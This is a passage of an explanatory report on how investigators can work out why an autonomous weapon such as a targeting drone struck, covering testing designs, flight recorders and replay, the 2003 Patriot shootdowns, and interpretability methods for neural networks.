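The saving in tests grows quickly as cues are added. Twenty cues form 190 pairs with four settings each, and eight well-chosen tests can include all 760 settings. According to the US standards institute NIST, the number of tests is roughly proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of cues, *v* is the number of values each can take and *t* is the size of the groups to cover. The number of tests therefore rises slowly with the number of cues but quickly with the size of the groups.

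NIST supports this method by arguing that one or two factors cause most software failures and that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six. This may not hold for neural networks, which can combine all their inputs at once. In Wan and Wang's study, sets of 25 tests that covered every pair found only 53 to 57% of the affected questions. Tests that started with the most severe changes found 65 to 68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%. The design treated the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, so a failure that needed one particular blur and one particular misspelling could depend on four factors, and a design that covers only pairs may miss it.

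These designs are also better at finding a fault than at explaining it. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, warn that the tests may not show which interaction caused the fault. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks a lorry only in test 2 of the table. The cause could be the net with the dust, the net without companions, or the dust without companions, because each of these pairs occurs only in that test. A fifth test with all three cues present would help. If the drone attacks again, the combination of net and dust is probably the cause. Lanus and Freeman suggest this kind of follow-up, but they knew of nobody who had used combinatorial methods to locate faults in AI systems.

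### Testing without the right answer

Metamorphic testing can be used when nobody knows the right output but testers know how the output should respond to a change. The Department of Defense guidebook describes two versions, one in which a change should alter the output in a known way and one in which it should make no difference. For example, painting out a launcher's rails should lower the drone's score, and removing the net should barely affect it. The drone that relies on nets fails both tests. The method saves labour because testers can use thousands of unlabelled pictures.

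*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds snow to a road or narrows the lane and sets a limit on how much error the driving system may then make. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that Lindvall and colleagues varied the surroundings of autonomous drones in similar simulated tests and found unstable behaviour, including collisions.

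Testers need cases in which the output should change as well as cases in which it should stay the same, because a drone that never attacked anything would pass every test of the second kind. They also have to decide which cues should matter and how much, since the test can't determine that. For example, a camouflage net is some evidence of a military vehicle, and an officer could reasonably want it to raise the score a little.

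### The smallest change that flips a decision

Testers can also have software search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The search needs no list of cues, so it can find one nobody suspected, but the result can be useless. The drone that scored 0.93 would hold its fire if the score fell below 0.9, and slightly dimming the image might be enough. Some networks also respond to changes that people can't see. The search could correctly identify such a change as reversing the decision, but a commander couldn't use that information.

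*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method for editing faces from "young" to "old" put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age were correlated in the pictures of men. The paper treats the patches as a defect and offers a method that avoids them. An investigator looking for shortcuts might prefer to keep them, since they could show that the classifier associates dark chins with age. She could test this by adding such a patch to new faces and changing nothing else.

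### Causes many steps back

A drone that steers itself makes a long series of choices, and the one that mattered may come well before the attack. For example, a turn east at 5:31 might put the sun behind a lorry at 5:40, leaving only the lorry's outline visible. An engineer who edits only the final image will learn how the outline affected the attack but will miss the turn. To find it, she has to rerun the flight in a simulator from earlier moments, changing one thing each time.

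Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, automated a search of this kind. They count an earlier state as a cause if failure is more likely after it than in comparable runs that avoid it. In one test, a simulated F-16 had to climb from 1,000 feet to about 1,400 without exceeding its g-force limits, while turbulence could push it into several different states. Failure was certain from one of these states, at 1,293 feet, because the aircraft had climbed so fast that the autopilot corrected sharply and broke the g-force limit. An investigator who looked only at the last moment would have blamed the correction and missed the earlier state that led to it.

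Long chains of events are slow to search. Searching one F-16 model with 13,842 states took more than two and a half hours, although grouping similar states cut this to under seven minutes. A moon-landing model of about the same size, but with shorter chains, took 37 seconds even without grouping. The researchers invented the probabilities of the disturbances, so the experiment shows that the method works on a known model. An investigator of a real flight would first have to build such a model.

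The rest of the world must also respond realistically to the changed action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) found that software which generates future camera views does this poorly, because it does not use what actually happened after the moment of the change. If a pedestrian really stepped into the road three seconds later, she should probably do so in the alternative version too. Giving the software evidence of those later events recovered much of what its predictions had missed.

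*WhatIf* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, compares the action a robot chose with the best alternative under the same reconstructed conditions. If no alternative would have done better, the choice did not cause the failure. If a drone blown off course by a gust had no better action available, for example, the investigator would look at the decision to launch it in such weather.

### Cues that nobody listed

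Controlled variation tests only the cues someone has listed, and networks can use cues that few operators would think to list. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types but left out images of ten types taken from one radar angle. The networks recognised those ten types at that angle only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when training included no vehicles from that angle. They mistook 89.5% of the images for one of the other 30 types. Shaya's explanation is that the networks used the angle itself as a cue, having learned that an image from that angle always showed one of those 30 types.

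One remedy is to use software to list the cues to test. Panda and colleagues removed every object that a detection program could find, which is how they identified the tennis racket as a cue. But an object detector won't find cues such as shadows, viewing angles or the padding at the edge of a photograph.

Lanus and Freeman describe a broader method, in which engineers record the conditions of each picture, retrain the recogniser without pictures that have certain combinations of conditions, and see whether it performs worse. In satellite pictures of aircraft, the landscape, time of day and image resolution all affected performance, while the season affected only how many of the aircraft the recogniser found. The method requires many rounds of training and covers only conditions that somebody recorded.

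### Edited and simulated images

An edit can change more than the tester intended. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three programs that remove objects from street scenes. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers still inspected the edited scenes and discarded flawed ones, including one where the car was gone but the red glare of its tail light remained.

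Human raters can judge only what they can see, and they are less useful for radar images. The engineer can address both problems with a control edit, using the same program to remove an irrelevant bush about as big as the net. If the drone's score falls just as much, the editing itself may be responsible. If it doesn't, she can be more confident that the net matters, though the program may still leave different traces when it edits a net.

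Simulated images have a similar weakness, because a cue's effect in the simulator may differ from its effect in the field. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that recognisers trained on simulated radar images do not work well on real ones. A recogniser trained on real images could be just as unreliable on simulated ones.

The best remedy is to use real vehicles and the real sensor. A crew can put a net over a lorry, fly the drone past, take the net off and fly past again. They might manage a few dozen scenes, but not thousands, and they can't do it in territory the enemy holds. A sensible compromise is to make edited copies of those scenes and compare the results. If the real net and the edited one change the score by about the same amount, the edited images are probably good enough for similar terrain.

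### From an average effect to one strike

*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) distinguishes general causation, such as whether smoking causes cancer, from actual causation, which concerns what led to a particular event. Most of the experiments above measure general causation, but an investigator of a strike needs to know the actual cause.

Suppose the drone attacks 90 of 100 test lorries when they are under nets, and 30 of the same 100 when they are not. The net raises the chance of attack by 60 percentage points on average. It must have caused the attacks on at least 60 of the lorries, and on at most 70, because only 70 escape without a net. So of the 90 lorries attacked under nets, between 67% and 78% would otherwise have escaped. If the drone later destroys a lorry under a net, the net probably caused the attack, but the drone may well have attacked that lorry anyway.

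The average can also hide a cause completely. If dust raises the scores of some vehicles and lowers the scores of just as many others, its average effect could be zero even though dust decided several of the attacks.

The remedy is to test the image from the strike itself. If a good recording of it survives, an engineer can edit out the net and run the same software on the edited image. If the score drops below the 0.9 threshold, the drone would not have attacked without the net. But this test is open to the same doubts as any other that uses an edited image.

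The "but for" test also fails when two cues were each enough to trigger the attack. If the net and the companions were two such cues, removing either one changes nothing, and the test wrongly finds that neither was a cause. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) avoids this by defining a set of actions as the cause of an outcome if changing all of them would have changed the outcome and changing only some of them would not. If the same definition is applied to cues, the net and the companions together are the cause. But the engineer then has to test removing cues in groups, and 20 cues form 1,140 groups of three.

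According to the same paper, naming an actual cause requires a full causal model and the exact values of every random influence. This requirement is modest for a recogniser that scores a single image, because the image already contains the sensor's noise. If a policy steered a drone for ten minutes, the investigator would also need to know the wind and any random numbers the software used. Without them, she can estimate the probability that the drone would have spared the lorry, but she can't be certain.

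## Recording an engagement and replaying it

What anyone can learn about a strike depends heavily on what the designers decided to record, often years earlier. The engineer could edit the camouflage net out of the drone's last image only because the image had survived. Without it, she would have had a wrecked vehicle, the operator's testimony and perhaps a log entry giving the score as 0.93.

### What the record has to contain

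For the drone's attack at 5:40, an investigator would want at least these items:

| Item | What it is for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The image that the recogniser received | Engineers can edit it and run the recogniser on it again | They know the score but can't test what produced it |
| Time stamps from a single clock | Investigators can put events in order | Nobody can tell whether a warning about civilians arrived before the drone dived |
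| Software and model version | Engineers know which weights computed the score | They may test a retrained recogniser that relies on something else |
| Settings, such as the 0.9 threshold and the permitted area | Investigators know which limits applied on that flight | An attack at 0.87 could be a software fault or a setting that the operator changed |
| Intermediate classifications, with scores | Engineers can find the stage that went wrong | A recogniser that mistook a lorry looks the same as a tracker that confused two vehicles |
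| Rejected candidates | Investigators know what else the software considered | A real launcher that scored 0.89 leaves no trace |
| Messages received, such as orders and map updates | Investigators can separate bad information from bad processing | They may blame the recogniser for wrong coordinates |
| The operator's actions and screen | Investigators know what the operator did and could have seen | An operator who ignored a warning looks the same as one who never saw it |

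The image needs the most care because other software usually crops, resizes or compresses the camera's picture before it reaches the recogniser, and this can create a cue. In the experiments by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the padding that a network used to recognise aeroplanes came from a program that made photographs square. A recording taken directly from the camera would not have included that padding. The drone should therefore store images as the recogniser received them, along with some of the originals so that engineers can check the steps in between.

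Part of the record is kept outside the drone. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, Massingham and McKenzie point out that the International Criminal Court can generally convict only people who intended an unlawful result or knew it was virtually certain, so recklessness isn't enough. They want armed forces to document how the findings of a weapon review are distributed, and to give investigators access to those documents, so that a court can establish what a commander knew.

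### Replaying the flight

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the same software version to reproduce a past decision. For the drone, it might go like this:

1. Investigators copy the record, lock away the original and check that the copy is complete.
2. Engineers rebuild the system with the same software, weights and settings, preferably on the same kind of computer.
3. They feed in the images, messages and operator commands in the original order and at the original times.
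4. They compare every intermediate result with the logged one. A matching attack isn't enough, because the rebuilt system could attack the same vehicle after computing quite different scores.
5. If the results match, they change one thing, such as the net, and run the replay again.

If the replay succeeds up to the fourth step, engineers know that this software computed 0.93 from this image. That rules out a corrupted log or the wrong software version. Neither the log nor the replay shows what in the image produced that score, so engineers still have to run the experiment in the fifth step or examine the network.

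Replay can fail even when the record is good. Language models, for example, usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different recommendations. Engineers can often repeat the choices if the record includes the random seed. Otherwise, they can run the request 1,000 times to estimate how likely a recommendation was. If the model proposes attacking the lorry in 300 of those runs, the officer had about a 30% chance of seeing that proposal, give or take three percentage points.

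Different hardware can also change the result, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A network adds up millions of numbers, and two processors may add them in different orders. The difference in the final score is usually tiny, but if the threshold for attacking is 0.9, a change from 0.9000001 to 0.8999999 could make the weapon hold fire.

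Lost inputs are a more ordinary problem. If a radio message is missing from the record, engineers can replay the flight with each plausible version of the message. If the drone attacks every time, the gap probably doesn't matter. The drone's computer may also have been busy and skipped images that a faster laboratory computer would process, so the log should list the images that the recogniser used.

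A learned policy that steers the drone is harder to replay than a recogniser. The recorded images show the view along the path the drone flew. If the policy turns slightly earlier in the replay than it did in flight, the next image no longer matches the position the drone would be in, and engineers need a simulator from then on.

If the software keeps learning in flight, the weights that chose the target at 5:40 may no longer exist at 5:45. The drone would have to save copies of its weights during the flight. A network with 25 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, so one copy a minute would come to 12 gigabytes over two hours. Disabling learning in flight is simpler, and also means the drone flies with the version that testers approved.

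### Getting the data off the drone

The volume of data depends mostly on whether the drone keeps images or only results. For example, its camera might take 30 colour pictures a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three bytes per pixel. The recogniser might examine ten smaller pictures a second, each 640 by 640 pixels, and score ten vehicles in each, with 100 bytes of text per vehicle.

| What the drone stores | Per second | Over two hours |
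|---|---|---|
| All camera images, uncompressed | 187 megabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| The recogniser's input images, uncompressed | 12 megabytes | 88 gigabytes |
| Text log of scores | 10 kilobytes | 72 megabytes |

A drone that returns to base could carry all of this on a small storage device, but one that dives into its target has to send its record by radio first. Over a link of five megabits a second, the text log would use less than 2% of the capacity, but the recogniser's images would need about 20 times what the link can carry. Unless the drone selects what to send, the scores are therefore the data most likely to survive, and the images needed to explain them are lost.

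Instead of sending every image, the drone could send only the one that triggered the attack. One of the recogniser's images would take about two seconds to transmit, so the drone could send it while still diving. That image would have been enough for the experiment with the net, but not for investigating a mistake that began with a turn nine minutes earlier. The transmission would also fail if the enemy was jamming the link.

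Road vehicles have a related problem. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) notes that once a vehicle's recorder is damaged, nobody can restore or verify its data, and proposes tamper-proof storage outside that device. Drones flying in a group could similarly keep copies of one another's records, though this would help only if some of them returned.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record. A common safeguard is a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, and headquarters receives the latest hash during the flight, rewriting an early entry later will produce a mismatch. A match doesn't prove that an entry was true when the drone recorded it, or that the recorder was on the whole time.

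The need for secrecy is a reason to record less, because stored images and scores would help an enemy who captured them work out what fools the recogniser. Encryption reduces that risk, but a military may have the same reason to withhold the record from a court or a bereaved family.

### Proposals for a standard recorder

Commanders may also worry that a recorder will interfere with the weapon. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say precisely how well the Patriot had performed. There was strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9% of launches.

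Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft technical standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. That would address part of the commanders' worry, although sending the data still uses some of the robot's computing power.

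The draft covers sensor readings, motor commands and actual positions, text commands and the robot's replies. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The suggested rates are one entry every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one camera image about every ten seconds. These rates may suit a slow robot in a care home, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover half a kilometre between images. Winfield and colleagues also specify a non-cryptographic checksum for each entry. It can reveal accidental damage, but a competent forger could compute a new one.

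Another field holds a code for the robot's decision and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a robot turns left and logs "obstacle detected". That reason is useful if the robot follows a simple rule to turn away from obstacles. The equivalent entry for the drone would be "launcher detected", which only restates the conclusion an investigator wants explained.

The engineering body IEEE has written a broader standard on transparency, numbered 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which the IEEE has since ratified, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). For accident investigators, the draft sets five levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

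1. A device records the situation around the robot and can play it back.
2. A log stores sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with dates and times.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. Designers provide tools that help investigators visualise the log.

An assessor checks whether each feature is present. The draft also requires information to be honest, so a false reason would not comply. But an assessor can't tell from the log alone whether a neural network's logged reason is true. The drafters debated whether a log was enough or whether people needed an explanation in context. Some saw a risk in such explanations, because the system would be interpreting its own behaviour and could introduce errors.

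*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) is more optimistic, suggesting that a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the robot reasons by written rules, because someone has assigned a meaning to each state. But the internal states of the drone's recogniser are long lists of numbers, so storing them would make the record larger but no easier to understand.

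Designers also have to decide when the recorder should save data. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that many car recorders save nothing after a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, because the airbag doesn't inflate. A drone that saved data only when it attacked would similarly have no record of a launcher it overlooked.

The HALO Act, the bill in the U.S. Senate that would require records of decision logic, would also require anti-tamper mechanisms in a weapon's hardware and software. Another clause would stop unmanned weapons from selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail or degrade. The clause is meant to maintain control, but it would also help record-keeping, because a drone that has a working link when it selects a target can also send data home. Testing grounds can already collect data over such links. Under a U.S. Air Force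 manual, safety boards are to review telemetry and control-system data after certain mishaps with full-size target drones, which fly under the control of a ground system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. The Patriot classified objects by written criteria, so investigators did not have to work out what a neural network had learned.

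The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which prompts an aircraft to identify itself by a code. The criteria were "very broad" because they were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent, and it did not answer the IFF signal.

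Because the Patriot's classification criteria were readable, the inquiry could answer questions that would have required experiments if the system had been a trained network. The board could say that a reply on the encrypted IFF channel would have prevented the classification. It also judged that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It could recommend a narrower rule, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

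The board of inquiry was less certain about why the Tornado had not replied. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF before the flight, and the board found that the navigator had not switched it off, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission. Although the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the wreckage, it called a power failure only the "most likely" explanation. Some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A perfect record from the Patriot would not have settled the question, because it could show only that no reply had arrived.

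The battery could not use the unencrypted channel either, because nobody had loaded its codes. The board thought the codes might have been missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It named eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route. The American account was narrower. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, the device that answers IFF signals, and found no negligence by the crew. Both accounts may be accurate, but someone who read only the American one might repair the transponder and leave the broad criteria unchanged.

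Even the time the crew had to decide is unclear. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, may have been counting from a later moment. A published log with time stamps could settle this. The answer affects how much blame the crew deserves, because a minute might have been long enough to ask another unit about the aircraft.

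Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify objects. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, adds that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

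The tests could not easily have shown how often the weakness would lead to a fatal shootdown. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, so the two shootdowns amount to a rate of about one in 20,000 flights. By the calculation for runs without failures, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a shootdown, in similar conditions, to put the upper limit on the rate that low. The engineers who already knew about the misclassification had better evidence than any such count, because they could work out from the criteria which friendly aircraft were at risk.

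The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq. According to a Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and became more confident because their reports agreed. The summary did not explain how they made the mistake. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, wrote of the Patriot incidents in general that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

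Hawley's fuller account in *Patriot Wars* (2017) is that radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft. If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was poor evidence of a real missile, because the same interference could have misled both.

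After the loss of the Tornado, units began keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. When the false missile appeared, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker then found the F/A-18. But according to Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch. A command log could show that the officer had readied the launchers and that a missile was then launched, but investigators would have to ask him whether he had meant to fire.

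## Looking inside the trained model

Replaying the drone's flight can confirm that its software gave the vehicle under the net a score of 0.93, and editing out the net can show that the score depended on it. Neither test shows how the network got from the image to the score. Engineers who have the weights can record every number the network computes along the way, which nobody can do with a soldier's brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

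### Dividing a score among the pixels

An attribution method assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output. For images, software usually shows the shares as a heat map in which pixels with larger shares are brighter.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced one well-known method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It gradually turns a baseline image, often a completely black one, into the real image and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the score along the way. The share of pixel *i* is

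IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here *x* is the real image, *x*′ is the baseline, and *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ are the brightness of pixel *i* in each. The function *f* gives the recogniser's score. As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline fades into the real image. The fraction in square brackets is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises as pixel *i* gets brighter, and the integral averages that rate over the whole fade.

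Suppose a toy recogniser takes two pixels as input and its score is *x*₁ × *x*₂. Both pixels are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the real image. During the fade both equal α, so the gradient for the first pixel is also α, and its average from 0 to 1 is ½. Each pixel therefore gets a share of ½, and the shares add up to 1, the difference between the two images' scores. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the shares add up to this difference for any differentiable function. If the drone's recogniser scores its last image 0.93 and a black image 0.02, the shares of all the pixels add up to 0.91.

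Computers approximate the integral by taking steps along the fade. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to get within 5%, but how to choose the baseline was still an open question. The choice of baseline can change the result. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the real image gets a share of exactly zero, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. If the recogniser had learned to rely on the black shadow beneath a net, the heat map would show no contribution from it.

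Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to this claim, and proves that the method is unique under different sets of axioms. The axioms are reasonable rules for dividing up a score, but a method can satisfy them and still omit what an investigator needs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their 2017 paper does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. In the toy example, each pixel gets half the credit, although neither could have raised the score without the other.

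### A Shapley value by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a recogniser, the members are cues and the winnings are the score. The share of cue *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of cues that leaves out cue *i*. Here *n* is the total number of cues, |*S*| is the number of cues in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those cues are present. The second bracket is how much the score rises when cue *i* joins the group. The factorials weight the groups so that φᵢ is the average rise over all possible orders of adding the cues.

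Take the net and the launch rails in the drone's last image. The score is 0.93 with both and 0.31 with only the rails. Suppose it is 0.91 with only the net and 0.25 with neither. With two cues, both weights are ½:

- Net: ½ × (0.91 − 0.25) + ½ × (0.93 − 0.31) = 0.64
- Rails: ½ × (0.31 − 0.25) + ½ × (0.93 − 0.91) = 0.04

The shares add up to 0.68, the difference between 0.93 and 0.25. Here the method gives a fair picture, because the net matters a lot and the rails hardly matter.

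It does worse when cues interact. The next table has invented scores for two other recognisers, each shown a lorry under a net with military vehicles beside it.

| Cues present | Recogniser for which either cue is enough | Recogniser that needs both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Net only | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Companions only | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In both columns, the net and the companions each get a share of 0.37. But training the recogniser to ignore nets would prevent the attack only if the recogniser needed both cues. If either was enough, the companions would still trigger the attack. Investigators should ask for the four scores as well as the shares, because averaging the scores hides this difference.

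With many cues there are too many combinations to score, so software samples some of the orders and estimates the average. Someone also has to decide what it means for a cue to be absent. Painting out a net, for example, raises the same doubts as in any experiment with edited images.

### Whether heat maps show the real cause

A heat map that outlines a rocket launcher may not show what the network learned, because a program that only traced the edges in the picture would outline it too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests for this problem. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and makes the heat map again. Everything the network learned is in its weights, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what it learned. The second trains a network on the same pictures with shuffled labels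 and checks whether its maps differ from the original ones.

Some popular attribution methods produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as examples. An investigator who used them could have produced much the same map from an untrained network.

Later work made this conclusion less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images used. The study created images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map should highlight that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed the test on these images, and their maps highlighted the correct object.

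Heat maps are therefore more reliable when the possible causes are in different parts of the picture. They would help with the lorries parked beside a tank, but much less with the drone, because the net lies on top of the launcher and a bright patch there could be due to either. Passing a random-weights test doesn't solve this, since it shows only that a map depends on the network's training in some way.

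Radar target recognition is a favourable case for heat maps, because the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, known as clutter, occupy different pixels. Shaya describes a study by Heiligers and Huizing of a network that was 97.6% accurate on ten military vehicles. Their heat maps indicated that it relied on clutter for six of the ten. The experiments in which networks recognised vehicles from the background alone point to the same fault, using a quite different method.

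Researchers have used Shapley values on radar images too. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces recognisers' reliance on the background to the data, in which a vehicle's brightness relative to its background, and the texture of that background, correlate with the type of vehicle. *IRASNet* (2024) compares how much target, shadow and clutter contribute to the decisions of several recognisers. Clutter's share ranged from 0.06 to 0.36. A buyer could set a contractual limit on that share, although a manufacturer might then train the network to score well on the measure without reducing its reliance on clutter.

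### Reading the network's internal states

At each layer, the network turns the image into a list of numbers called activations. An engineer can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to find out whether they contain information about nets. She might record the activations for 1,000 images with nets and 1,000 without, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest.

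A probe that is right 97% of the time may have learned to recognise nets by itself, from activations that contain little more than the original picture. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore cites Hewitt and Liang's rule that researchers should compare a probe with one trained on a control task of similar complexity. Even a probe that does far better than its control shows only that the information is present. The recogniser might, for example, carry information about the time of day and never use it.

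A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot. It is a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations as a sum of features, using only a few of its many thousands of features at once. Engineers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several. They look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "net". The name is a guess, and a feature called "net" might really respond to dappled shade.

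Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features were useful for detecting harmful requests to a language model, Gemma 2. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from different sources for the hardest test, which included requests disguised in ways not found in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect even on the new examples. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap, and the team made this research a lower priority.

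The autoencoders did work well for finding formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut, so the team removed them before running the comparison. Finding such shortcuts is close to what a weapons investigator would want to do, though Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found these by simpler means, given more time.

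Sam Marks of Anthropic disputes what the experiment shows about sparse autoencoders. He argues that a classifier restricted to a few of their features might do no better than an ordinary probe on new data, even if the full set captured everything in the activations. A 2026 position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. That would make them useful to an investigator who doesn't yet suspect that nets were involved.

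But discovery works only if the autoencoder finds the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An investigator who finds no "net" feature therefore cannot conclude from this that the network does not respond to nets.

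### From correlation to cause

Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the output. The engineer runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation.

For the drone, she could use the last image (0.93) and the copy without the net (0.31). Copying a whole layer would usually prove little, because in many networks all the input to later layers passes through it, so the score would automatically become 0.93. So she copies only the "net" feature into the run without the net. If the score rises to 0.87, the feature has restored 0.56 of the 0.62 difference, or about 90%. She then deletes the feature from the run with the net. If the score falls to 0.40, the high score also depended on the feature. As a control, she repeats both steps with an unrelated feature that is about equally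 active.

| Step | What the engineer learns about the net | Correlation or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which pixels receive most of the score | Depends on the method, so an edited image has to confirm it |
| Probe | The activations contain information about nets | Correlation |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature is active when there is a net | Correlation |
| Circuit tracing | A possible path from the net to the score | A hypothesis about the cause |
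| Activation patching | Changing the feature changes the score | Cause, for the images tested |

Circuit tracing tries to follow a decision through many such features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable replacement, with 30 million features, for parts of the model, then graphed how the active features influenced one another on a given prompt.

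One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and from that "Austin", though a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed. Because the graph described the replacement model, the researchers then tested the original model. When they suppressed its "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the original model used the intermediate step.

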